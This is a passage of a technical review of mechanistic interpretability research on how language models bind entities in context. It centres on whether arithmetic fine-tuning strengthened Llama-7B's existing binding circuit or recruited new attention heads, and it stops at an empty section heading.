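# Do fine-tuning and reasoning reinforcement learning strengthen a language model's binding circuits or build new ones?

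## Binding, state tracking and the ways training could improve them

Entity tracking is the ability to answer questions about people, objects or variables described earlier in a text. A language model needs it to follow a story, a chess game or a computer program. Researchers usually test it by listing the contents of several boxes, often seven ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on), and ending with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Further training on program code or arithmetic has raised models' scores on this test, but it isn't obvious what changed inside the models. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known answer, concluding that the training improved mechanisms the original model already had. It is a separate question whether this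 also holds for other kinds of training, particularly reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

To complete the sentence about Box F, a model has to link the apple to F and keep that pair separate from the other six, which is called binding. Nothing in the item changes, so the task is a lookup, but its design makes it slightly harder. Prakash and colleagues gave the boxes random letters and put each object before its box in the list, while the question names the box first. If both had used the same word order, a model could have found the longest matching stretch of text and copied the word after it. Guessing at random among the seven objects scores 14 per cent.

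If we add "Put the watch into Box Q. Move the apple in Box F to Box Q." before the question, Box Q ends up with a computer, a watch and an apple, and Box F is empty. A model that only looked up the original pairs would still place the apple in F. State tracking means working out the current contents after a sequence of changes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses items of this kind with three operations (put, remove and move) and treats binding as a prerequisite for state tracking. The order of the changes can also matter. If the apple starts in F, emptying F into Q and then Q into X leaves it in X, but making the same two moves in reverse order leaves it in Q.

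A model can be good at binding and poor at state tracking, so a claim that some training "improves entity tracking" is incomplete until we know which kind of item the researchers used. Claims about binding capacity have the same problem, because the term can mean either the number of pairs or the number of changes that a model handles correctly when it answers directly. A direct answer is one given without a chain of thought, the intermediate text that many current models write before they answer. A model that writes a chain of thought can list the contents of every box after every move.

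### Inside a forward pass

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. One run through the whole stack, called a forward pass, produces one new token. To write a sentence, the model runs the stack again for each token, with everything written so far as input.

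The vector at each token position works like a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe this total as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it:

stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Only the attention heads carry information between positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Most research on binding studies the heads because binding requires the word "apple" to influence a prediction made many tokens later.

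An attention head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query determines what the head looks for from the current position, the key determines which queries a position matches, and the value is the content the head copies from that position. The head takes the dot product of the current query with the key at every position up to and including the current one, divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key vector, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values, multiplies that sum by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

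In the box example, suppose a head at the final "the" has a query that matches the key at "apple". The head puts most of its attention weight on "apple" and copies the value there, which the model can use to produce the right word. An earlier head can help by changing the later head's query, which affects where it attends, or by changing the value at "apple", which affects what it copies. When a model improves, either where the later head attends or what it copies may have improved.

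A circuit is a small set of such components that together carry out a task. Prakash and colleagues found one for the box items in Llama-7B, a model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023. The circuit consists of attention heads at particular token positions.

### From correlation to cause

The easiest way to look for information inside a model is with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property (say, which box holds the apple) from the model's activations, the numbers it computes during a forward pass. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may ignore what a probe can decode, and that a powerful enough probe can find patterns in noise.

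In ablation, the crudest intervention, researchers disable a head by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, then check whether the score drops. A drop means the head was necessary for the behaviour, but the result is inconclusive if the score holds, because models often contain redundant pathways and another head may take over.

Activation patching is more informative. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs: one on the original input, one on an altered input, and one that repeats either of these with a single component's activation replaced by its activation from the other. Putting an activation from the altered run into the original run tests whether the component is necessary, while doing the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

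With a well-chosen altered input, patching can also show what kind of information a head carries, which attention weights alone show less clearly. In one design by Prakash and colleagues, the main run's prompt lists a document, a pot and a cross in three boxes, with a question about the box holding the document. The other run's prompt lists a book, a cup and a computer, with a question about the box holding the computer, which comes third. Researchers then insert some heads' outputs from the second run into the first. If the answer becomes "computer", the heads carry the object itself. If it becomes "cross", they carry something like "third in the list", and the model has applied that position to the main run's list.

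Researchers usually measure a whole circuit by its faithfulness. They disable all the heads outside the circuit and divide the remaining accuracy by the full model's accuracy. This ratio can be lower in one model than another even when the circuit performs equally well in both. A circuit that scores 60 per cent alone has a faithfulness of 1.0 in a model that scores 60 per cent, but 0.75 in a model that scores 80 per cent, because the rest of the second model contributes more. Perfect scores are also unlikely, since a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues.

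Steering means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream during a forward pass. If adding a vector thought to represent "third in the list" changes the answer to the third object, that is evidence that the direction influences the answer. It is weaker evidence about how the model works without steering, because the added vector can disturb several features at once or act through a route the model doesn't normally use.

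### The kinds of training

Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Continued pretraining on code trains that model further in the same way, but on programs. Programs constantly assign values to variables and later change them, so code is an obvious candidate for improving both binding and state tracking.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example questions and answers, raising the probability of the tokens in the answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds the products of small, trainable matrices to them. This limits how training can change the model, so a finding about a LoRA-trained model may not carry over to a fully fine-tuned one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better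 answer relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers problems with checkable solutions, usually in mathematics or programming, and a program rewards the correct answers. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes tokens in above-average attempts more probable and tokens in below-average attempts less probable. Two features of this procedure matter for binding. If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group, so training builds on what the model can already do at least occasionally. The reward also usually depends only on the final answer, so a model can get more reward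 by writing more useful intermediate text, without improving what it can do in a single forward pass.

### Four explanations of a better score

Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of the box items correctly before training and 80 per cent afterwards. At least four things could explain the improvement.

Training may have strengthened the existing circuit, so that the same heads do the same job with a stronger signal. In that case, the base model's circuit, run alone inside the trained model, should recover most of the trained model's score, and patching each group of heads should have the same kind of effect in both models. Prakash and colleagues added a more direct test, cross-model activation patching (CMAP). They give both models the same input and insert the trained model's activations into the base model, one group of heads at a time. If the base model then does better, the inserted activations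 contain the improvement. But CMAP doesn't show where the improvement began, because a head's output depends on everything computed before it, including by any new components in earlier layers.

If the extra correct answers instead come from new machinery, the old circuit running alone in the trained model should fall well short of the full model's accuracy, and disabling heads outside that circuit should hurt the trained model much more than the base model. "New machinery" could mean either that new heads carry out the old algorithm or that the model has learned a new one. To establish a new algorithm, researchers would need patching results that differ in kind between the two models, for instance heads that carry list positions in the base model and object identities in the trained one.

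The base model may also already have a working circuit that the test's format doesn't activate. For example, it might bind variables to values in a program but fail on the same pairs in an English sentence. Experiments on the base model alone can test this. If different wording or a few worked examples in the prompt raise its score to the trained model's level, the weights already contained the ability. Researchers can also copy activations from a run in the format that works into a run in the format that fails. If this restores the correct answer, training only needed to activate the circuit. It is harder to prove that the base model lacks a circuit because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a feature that appears only in the fine-tuned model may still have a usable counterpart in the original.

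The remaining explanation is that the model now writes the state out ("Box Q: computer, watch, apple") and reads it back, while its direct answers are no better. If so, the gain should disappear when researchers require an immediate answer, and a false entry inserted into the written list should show up in the answer. Tang and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work in which a chain of thought eases the limit that a fixed number of layers places on a single forward pass. The model still needs binding to find the right line in its notes, but that lookup is easier than the original problem, so a model could get much better at the whole task while its binding circuit stayed the same.

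More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model might keep only some of the twenty extra points without its chain of thought, and those points might come from old heads with a stronger signal plus some new heads that do the same job. Only a new algorithm would be a real alternative to strengthening, and even then a model could use the old method on some items and the new one on others.

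There is fairly good evidence, mostly from pretraining, that new heads don't imply a new algorithm. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from throughout training. In one task, the model must work out which of two named people receives a drink. In the 160-million-weight model, one head began copying the correct name after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, when other heads took over. The measured contribution of each step in the procedure stayed stable throughout, in this model and in larger ones.

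In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a similar turnover for grammatical agreement ("the keys to the cabinet are"). Two heads controlled the choice of verb early in the training of a one-billion-weight Pythia model, and a different head did so later. The change didn't bring a jump in accuracy, which was 99.0 per cent after 2,000 training steps and 94.8 per cent at the end.

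Fine-tuning also changes which components are in a circuit. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports added components mainly in the middle and later layers, and added and deleted connections mostly in the middle layers. The comparison includes only connections with importance scores above the 95th percentile, so a small change in score can move a connection near the cut-off into or out of the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that such differences can be misleading. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a single copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different, but so did circuits extracted repeatedly under identical conditions. Connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones and vice versa, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per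 cent of the circuits' performance.

Their method can detect a real difference between circuits. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of the models, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuits differed both in structure and in what they could do.

Training can also change what a circuit's heads do without changing which heads are in it, so an overlap between the heads found before and after training isn't enough to show that the algorithm has survived.

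## From 2023: how a base model binds entities, and how many it can hold

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) tested a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights on short texts. In one example, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked for Bob's city. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same internal mark, called a binding ID, so Alice and France share one ID and Bob and Thailand share another. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country with his ID and answers "Bangkok".

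On this account the ID is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the word itself:

activation at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + vector for "second pair"

If that is right, replacing one ID with the other should change which words belong together, but not the words themselves. To find the difference between the two IDs, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over 500 texts and subtracted the average at the first country. The countries varied at random, so their effects cancelled out and left only the difference between the IDs. Adding this vector at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the IDs.

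The model answered at least 99 per cent of the questions correctly without the swap. The swap cut accuracy to 0 per cent for questions about the first person and 3 per cent for questions about the second. Accuracy this low means that the model consistently gave the other person's country, because damaged binding would have left it guessing between the two countries and right about half the time. Swapping the marks on the names had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent, because the two swaps cancelled out. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

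The IDs follow the order of the pairs, but they aren't simply the locations of the words in the text. Attention heads receive each token's location separately. When Feng and Steinhardt altered that information so that the two names appeared to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed. The IDs also carry over at least partly from one task to another. In lists of three pairs, the researchers erased the IDs and put in others. Accuracy was 88 per cent with IDs from the same task, 71 per cent with IDs from a task about coloured shapes, 47 per cent with IDs from biographies and 30 per cent (roughly chance) with none. The interventions worked better in larger models, and in one question-answering task the model used a different method.

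Mixtures of real IDs also worked as IDs if the two in use were far enough apart, but accuracy dropped to about 50 per cent when they were nearly equal. A long list needs many IDs, so binding could fail because they are too close together, but lists of two or three pairs are too short to test this.

### Four groups of heads in Llama-7B

Feng and Steinhardt changed activations at whole token positions, so their experiments don't show which heads write the marks and which read them. The circuit that Prakash and colleagues published in February 2024 answers much of this question for Llama-7B. To see how its four groups of heads work together, suppose a list of seven boxes begins with an apple in Box F, a computer in Box Q and a document in Box X, and the text ends "Box X contains the". The answer is "document", the third object.

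The first group of heads, the Structure Readers, works at the "X" in the list. These heads attend mainly to the segment containing that "X", "the document is in Box X", and add the information they collect to the residual stream at "X".

The Position Detectors work at the second "X", the one in the question. They attend back to the "X" in the list and copy information from it. The Structure Readers have already changed the stream there, which affects the value the Position Detectors copy. The "X" in the question then holds information that means roughly "third in the list".

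The Position Transmitters work at the final "the", where the model produces its answer. They copy "third in the list" from the "X" in the question, so this step also passes information by value.

The Value Fetchers also work at the final "the", mostly in later layers. The Position Transmitters' output changes the Value Fetchers' query so that it matches the key at "document". The Value Fetchers then copy the word from that position, and the model predicts it.

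This lookup is indirect because the circuit goes back to the object itself, when the model could have stored "document" at the "X" in the list and copied it from there. The circuit can't find the object by its box label, because attention only runs backwards. The model processes "document" before it reaches "Box X", so the "document" token can't contain information about which box the document is in. The later heads need another way to identify the right token, and its place in the list is enough.

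Prakash and colleagues checked this route by blocking attention between chosen tokens. The final token had to attend to the question's box label in earlier layers and to the correct object in later ones. Blocking its attention to a random earlier token did not hurt performance.

### Finding the circuit by path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything that comes after it. Path patching changes it only along the route to one later component, so it can show which heads feed which. Prakash and colleagues used 300 items and gave each one a noisy counterpart with a random question, random labels and random objects. They then inserted activations from the noisy run along one path at a time and calculated:

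score = (p_patch − p_org) / p_org

Here p_org is the probability of the correct word in the original run, and p_patch is its probability after patching. If patching a path lowers the probability of "document" from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.25. The most important paths have the most negative scores.

The researchers searched backwards from the final prediction. They first found the heads that directly affected it, which turned out to be the Value Fetchers, then the heads that affected those, and so on for two more steps. Path patching ranks heads but gives no natural cut-off, so the choice to keep 90 was somewhat arbitrary. The researchers then removed any head that added less than 1 per cent to the circuit's performance even when some of its most similar heads were disabled, which left 72. Heads are counted separately at each token, so the same head can count more than once, and one head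 in layer 11 belongs to three of the groups.

| Group | Works at | Heads before and after pruning | Full model's accuracy without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | box label in the list | 5, 5 | 58% |
| Position Detectors | box label in the question | 25, 20 | 4% |
| Position Transmitters | final token | 10, 7 | 23% |
| Value Fetchers | final token | 50, 40 | 19% |

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output. The circuit alone answered 66 per cent of 500 items correctly, the same as the full model, where chance is 14 per cent. Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, which is possible because a badly damaged model may not name any of the seven objects. The MLPs kept running, so the result is evidence about how information moves between tokens, but reveals little about how the model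 transforms it on the way.

The full model can mostly do without the Structure Readers, since removing them lowers its score by only eight points (right-hand column of the table). Without its Value Fetchers, it still answers 19 per cent of items correctly, whereas the isolated circuit drops to zero. Other heads must be able to do a little of the same work, perhaps as backups that only become active when the usual heads fail. The 72 heads are therefore enough to match the base model's score, but they aren't the only heads that can contribute to the task. A head that looks new after fine-tuning could already have been a backup in the base model.

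### Position or label?

The names of the groups come from a second method, desiderata-based component masking (DCM). It starts from pairs of prompts in which each hypothesis about a head predicts a different answer. The original run is again the one with the document (in Box X), the pot (Box Y) and the cross (Box Z), and it asks about Box X. The other run has the book in Box A, the cup in Box B and the computer in Box C, and comes in three versions that differ only in the question:

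- In the object version, the question is about Box B. Heads that carry the object itself will change the original answer to "cup".
- In the label version, the question is about Box Y, which only the original list contains. Heads that carry the label will change the answer to "pot".
- In the position version, which is the one already described, the question is about Box C. Heads that carry a position will change the answer to "cross".

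Patching one head at a time would miss heads that only have an effect together. DCM instead learns an on-off switch for every head in a group, using gradient descent to minimise

loss = −(score of the predicted answer) + 0.01 × (number of heads patched)

The first term favours heads that produce the predicted answer, and the second keeps their number small. In the object version, DCM selected all 40 Value Fetchers. In the position version, it selected 14 of the 20 Position Detectors and 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters. The Structure Readers didn't respond much to any version, so their name is based on where they attend, and their contribution is still unknown.

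The position version is good evidence against the simpler idea that the circuit passes on the box label. The two lists share no labels, so if the heads carried "Box C" into the original run, it would match nothing there.

The Position Transmitters seem to track the order of the object-box pairs rather than the order of the words, though the wording about a pair also seems to matter. In follow-up tests, Prakash and colleagues patched only these heads and varied the text of the other run. The model gave the predicted object 35 per cent of the time when that text began with filler, 25 per cent when it began with an extra object and box, and 18 per cent when it stated that the object "is not in" the box. The highest figure in these tests was 38 per cent, which is well above the 14 per cent expected from guessing but leaves a lot of the model's behaviour unexplained.

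### Lookbacks

Binding IDs and the circuit's positions seem to be two descriptions of the same thing, and later research connects them. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how language models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, process stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They found that the Llama model marks each character, container and drink by order of appearance, and they call these marks ordering IDs.

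The model uses the IDs in an operation called a lookback. It places one copy of an ID, the address, next to useful information at an earlier token, and another copy, the pointer, at the later token where that information is needed. The pointer helps form a query and the address helps form a key. Because the two match, an attention head can fetch the information stored beside the address.

The model uses two lookbacks to answer a question. Suppose Bob pours beer, Carla pours coffee, and the question is what is in Carla's container. The token "coffee" holds the IDs of Carla and her container, along with its own ID, "second drink". In the binding lookback, the model uses the IDs of Carla and her container in the question to find "second drink". In the answer lookback, it uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee".

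The most convincing experiment intervenes between these steps. It uses a second story that reverses the order of the characters and containers and has new drinks, so that its correct answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the final token's activations from that story into the original run. When they copied them at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original, so these layers must carry the ID. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea", because by then the model had retrieved the word.

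The answer lookback closely resembles the last step of the Llama-7B circuit, in which a position changes the Value Fetchers' query. Experiments on two other models, with 14 billion and 405 billion weights, gave similar results. But every story had only two characters and two containers, and the tests used only questions that the model had answered correctly. The tests therefore show how binding works when it succeeds, but measuring capacity would also require studying failures.

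### When the list gets longer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to twenty groups of entities and found that position often isn't enough. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. In a small version of their design, the first list is that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. The second list is that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the final token's activations from the second run into the first, just before the model fetched its answer.

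If those activations carry a position, the model should output "jam", because Ann comes second in the other list and jam comes second in the original. If they carry the name Ann, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the lexical mechanism, it should output "ale", her drink in the original list. In the third possibility, the reflexive mechanism, the activations contain a pointer to the answer "pie", and the model finds that word wherever it appears.

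The reflexive mechanism solves the problem in the box items. The label comes after the object, so the object's token can't contain the label. But the label's token can hold a pointer to the object, which the model can retrieve when it is later asked about the box. To show that this is a pointer rather than the answer itself, the researchers used an answer, "cod", that was missing from the original list. The model didn't output "cod" when they patched the same layer, but it did when they patched the next layer.

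With twenty groups, position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers from Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model. Many of the other answers were items close to the one that position predicted, as if the model had stored only an approximate position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more precise, and they contributed most where position was imprecise. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first, as it does in the box items.

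Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three in an equation for the score of item i:

score(i) = position weight × bell curve around p + lexical weight (if i is the lexical choice) + reflexive weight (if i is the reflexive choice)

Here p is the position from the patched run, and the bell curve is widest for positions in the middle of the list. The equation's predictions matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only one exact position reached 0.44, which is worse than giving every item the same probability. That version somewhat understates how well position alone can predict the model's probabilities, because a blurred position on its own scored between 0.69 and 0.84. Much of the improvement therefore comes from allowing the position to be imprecise.

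The vagueness grew as the researchers increased the number of groups from three to twenty, and the pattern was nearly the same when they padded the shorter lists with filler to equal length. It doesn't necessarily produce wrong answers. Patching makes the mechanisms indicate different items, but in an ordinary run they all indicate the same one, so the more precise mechanisms can correct a vague position.

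Some 2026 papers support this more complicated account. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates order and lexical information into different parts of the heads' queries and keys. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) considers people with several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. A single number can't distinguish these attributes, and the models used something closer to a grid, with one index for the person and another for the relation. Moving an activation from one cell to another changed the answer accordingly.

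### Measuring capacity

Binding capacity becomes measurable if we plot the accuracy of direct answers against the number of pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, a preprint from the company Efficient Computation, did this with lists of entities and one-word tasks. Each list ended with some distracting text and a question about one entity. They expressed accuracy with K pairs as a share of what the model could do with a single pair:

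retained performance = (accuracy with K pairs − chance) / (accuracy with one pair − chance)

The main measure, K50, is the number of pairs at which a model's accuracy above chance falls to half its value with one pair. Chance was 4 per cent, so a model that scores 95 per cent with one pair reaches K50 when its accuracy drops to about 50 per cent. Across eleven models with up to 3 billion weights, K50 grew roughly as the number of weights to the power 0.82. At that rate, doubling a model's size would multiply its K50 by about 1.8, although the fit is loose and the models come from only four families.

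A coarser survey of 29 models, with up to 12 billion weights, recorded the first list length at which accuracy fell below the same halfway point. The results ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the longest list in the survey. Size mattered much less here. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million weights to 12 billion, while the Qwen2.5 models went from 3 to 10 to 24 and then down to 16 as size increased. OLMo-2 scored 16 as a base model and after every later stage of training, including SFT and DPO. That is mild evidence against a large effect of those stages, but the measure is too coarse to rule out a modest one.

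These numbers depend heavily on the test. OPT-1.3B, which Meta released in 2022, has a capacity of 10 in the survey and 38 on the finer measure, so a score is useful mainly for comparing models on the same test.

A capacity of 18 pairs also doesn't mean that a model reliably remembers 18 pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted a curve to each model's results, with a slope β that describes how quickly performance falls. The number of pairs at which the model retains a share q of its performance is then

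K_q = K50 × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

With a K50 of 18 and a slope of 1, the model retains 90 per cent of its performance up to only 2 pairs. With a slope of 1.8, near the steepest reported, it retains 90 per cent up to about 5 pairs. Two models with the same K50 can therefore differ substantially in how many pairs they handle reliably.

Llama-7B's 66 per cent on seven boxes is one point on a curve like this. If training raises that score, the model may be able to hold more pairs, or it may retrieve every pair more reliably, including when there is only one. Testing only with seven boxes can't distinguish between these explanations.

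### Which step fails first

A model that answers wrongly may have failed to find the right pair, or may have found it and failed to use it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, looked for the second kind of error in lists of eight pairs. They trained a probe to read the correct answer from the activations at the end of the question. On the items that a model got wrong, the probe was right 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight answers. When the researchers kept the list fixed and changed only the entity in the question, the probe gave the new entity's answer about half the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for a probe that only detected which words were present.

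They also tested whether the information could affect the output. In lists of six pairs, they pushed the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average. The results were weaker in a second set of tests, which used a fixed layer. In four smaller models from outside the Pythia family, the push corrected at most 19 per cent of the errors, and pushing towards the known correct answer corrected no more than 38 per cent.

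So some errors happen late, after the right answer has reached the final token in a readable form. We can't confidently explain most of the wrong answers this way, because the probe failed on about two thirds of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results suggest that at least some of these errors start earlier. They found that the positions of middle items become hard to tell apart at the entities' own tokens, before the question begins, and that this gets worse as the list grows. When the model chooses wrongly, it also tends to pick a neighbour of the item that position indicates, as we would expect if it copies words well enough but sometimes selects the wrong pair.

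Marking and selecting the pair is therefore most likely to fail first. In the Llama-7B circuit, the Value Fetchers would then receive a vague position and fetch a neighbouring object. This is an inference from other models, because Prakash and colleagues tested the four groups only on lists of seven boxes.

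## February 2024: the same circuit after arithmetic fine-tuning

After finding the circuit in Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues looked for it in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared online, and Goat-7B was fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic problems using LoRA. Because LoRA restricts how the weights can change, the researchers also made FLoat-7B by fine-tuning all of Llama-7B's weights on Goat's data. The arithmetic problems don't involve boxes, so Goat's and FLoat's improvement on the box items is a side effect of the arithmetic training.

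The researchers first tested the original circuit in each fine-tuned model by keeping the same 72 heads running and disabling all the others.

| Model | Further training | Full model | The 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

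Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1 per cent. In Goat and FLoat, the old circuit alone does better than the whole of Llama-7B, which is good evidence that training strengthened something the base model already had. Vicuna's score barely changed, so its result shows that a circuit can survive fine-tuning but not how a model improves. The evidence about improvement comes from two models trained on the same arithmetic data.

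Prakash and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that the original and fine-tuned models use "the same circuit". In the full paper they wrote "primarily the same circuit", and the difference is large.

### Over half of the gain needs other heads

A faithfulness of 0.89 sounds nearly complete, but most of it reflects what Llama-7B could already do. If the old circuit had not improved at all, it would have scored 66 per cent in Goat, and its faithfulness would still have been 0.66 / 0.82 = 0.80. It is more useful to ask how much of Goat's 16-point gain the old heads show by themselves:

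share of the gain = (0.73 − 0.66) / (0.82 − 0.66) = 0.07 / 0.16 = 0.44

For FLoat, the share is 0.06 / 0.16, or 0.38. Disabling the heads outside the original circuit therefore removes nine of Goat's 16 points and ten of FLoat's 16.

These shares are rough because each accuracy, measured on 500 items, has a standard error of about two percentage points. The old circuit's seven-point improvement in Goat could easily be four points or ten.

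Accuracy losses from separate ablations also can't be added together, because the groups of heads depend on each other. In Llama-7B, removing the Position Detectors lowers accuracy by 62 points, removing the Position Transmitters lowers it by 43 and removing the Value Fetchers lowers it by 47. These losses total 152 points, more than the 66 the model had to begin with. Similarly, an old head may work better in the full Goat model than in the isolated circuit if new heads in earlier layers improve its input. We therefore can't treat the nine points that Goat loses without the other heads as those heads' separate contribution. FLoat's fine-tuning also changed the MLPs, which these tests leave running, so some of the improvement in its old circuit may come from them.

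### Circuits with 175 heads

Prakash and colleagues also searched for circuits from scratch in Goat and FLoat. They found a circuit of 175 heads in each model, with the same four groups at the same tokens as before. Each circuit scores within one point of its full model when run alone.

| Group | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B | Shared by Llama-7B and Goat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | 5 | 39 | 38 | 5 |
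| Position Detectors | 20 | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| Position Transmitters | 7 | 28 | 29 | 6 |
| Value Fetchers | 40 | 68 | 68 | 27 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 175 | 54 |

The researchers describe the larger circuits as approximately containing the original. This is generous, since only three quarters of the original heads reappear in the same group. Thirteen of Llama-7B's Value Fetchers are missing from Goat's, but the paper lists five of them among Goat's Position Transmitters. Those five may have changed function, or they may always have performed both functions to some degree.

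The growth from 72 heads to 175 is partly due to how the researchers searched. Before pruning, they kept 200 heads in each of the arithmetic models but only 90 in Llama-7B. They kept only five Structure Readers in Llama-7B, so they couldn't have found 39 there even if 39 had been active. A fair comparison of circuit sizes would start with the same number of heads in every model.

A comparison that runs each circuit in all four models is more useful:

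| Heads left running | Llama-7B | Vicuna-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 66% | 67% | 82% | 82% |
| 72 heads found in Llama-7B | 66% | 65% | 73% | 72% |
| 175 heads found in Goat-7B | 77% | 76% | 81% | 79% |
| 175 heads found in FLoat-7B | 69% | 70% | 76% | 82% |

Surprisingly, the base model, Llama-7B, scores 77 per cent with only Goat's 175 heads running, eleven points more than with all its heads. Prakash and colleagues suspect that Llama-7B contains negative heads, which work against the correct answer, and that disabling them helps. Whatever the reason, the base model could already use many of the heads that look new in Goat, so fine-tuning seems to have recruited them rather than built them.

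We can also use this table to divide Goat's gain into two parts. The same 175 heads score 77 per cent with Llama-7B's weights and 81 per cent with Goat's, an improvement of only four points. The other twelve points come from the remaining heads, which lower Llama-7B's score by eleven points but raise Goat's by one. On this reading, fine-tuning helped mostly by stopping the other heads from interfering.

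The gain divides very differently when measured with FLoat's circuit. Its 175 heads improve by 13 points between Llama-7B and FLoat, which leaves only three points for the remaining heads. Such a large difference is odd, because the paper describes Goat's and FLoat's circuits as very similar. The division evidently depends on exactly which heads are in the circuit, so I wouldn't put much weight on any single figure for how much of the gain came from stronger heads.

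### Whether the heads kept their functions

The old heads could also have stayed in the circuit but changed what they do. To test this, Prakash and colleagues again used the object, label and position versions of their prompts. In each fine-tuned model, they patched the heads that had carried an object or a position in Llama-7B. They used 500 new pairs of prompts and repeated the test ten times with different samples.

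The heads kept their functions after fine-tuning. The Value Fetchers still carried the object, and the Position Detectors and Position Transmitters still carried a position. The Value Fetchers became more effective in the fine-tuned models, improving by 20 per cent in Goat. The heads that carry positions performed about as well as before in Vicuna and Goat, and better in FLoat.

This covers only heads from the original circuit. To test the added heads, the researchers ran DCM again on the 175-head circuits. Each group of heads responded to the same version of the prompts as its counterpart in Llama-7B. They conclude that the added heads do exactly what the original ones do, and that fine-tuning therefore improved the existing mechanism.

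"Exactly" is too strong, because 86 of the 175 heads in Goat's circuit have no identified function, compared with 13 of 72 in Llama-7B. DCM selected 56 of Goat's 68 Value Fetchers, 15 of its 28 Position Transmitters and 18 of its 40 Position Detectors, and the function of the 39 Structure Readers is still unknown. DCM penalises large selections and will leave out a head that adds little, so the 86 heads aren't necessarily doing anything new. But the experiment doesn't show that they do the same thing as the others either.

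DCM also finds only the functions that its prompts test for. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found that models use pointers to the answer itself as well as positions. In the position version of the prompts, the two lists have no objects in common, so a pointer to "computer" from one list would match nothing in the other, and the test would miss it. If arithmetic training had made Goat rely more on such pointers and less on positions, these experiments would probably not have revealed the change.

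The researchers looked for a new algorithm and didn't find one, and the heads they could identify still carry the same kinds of information. This is evidence that fine-tuning didn't completely change the model's method. But the recruited heads are not part of the old circuit, and Goat loses more than half of its improvement without heads outside that circuit.

### Moving activations from Goat into Llama-7B

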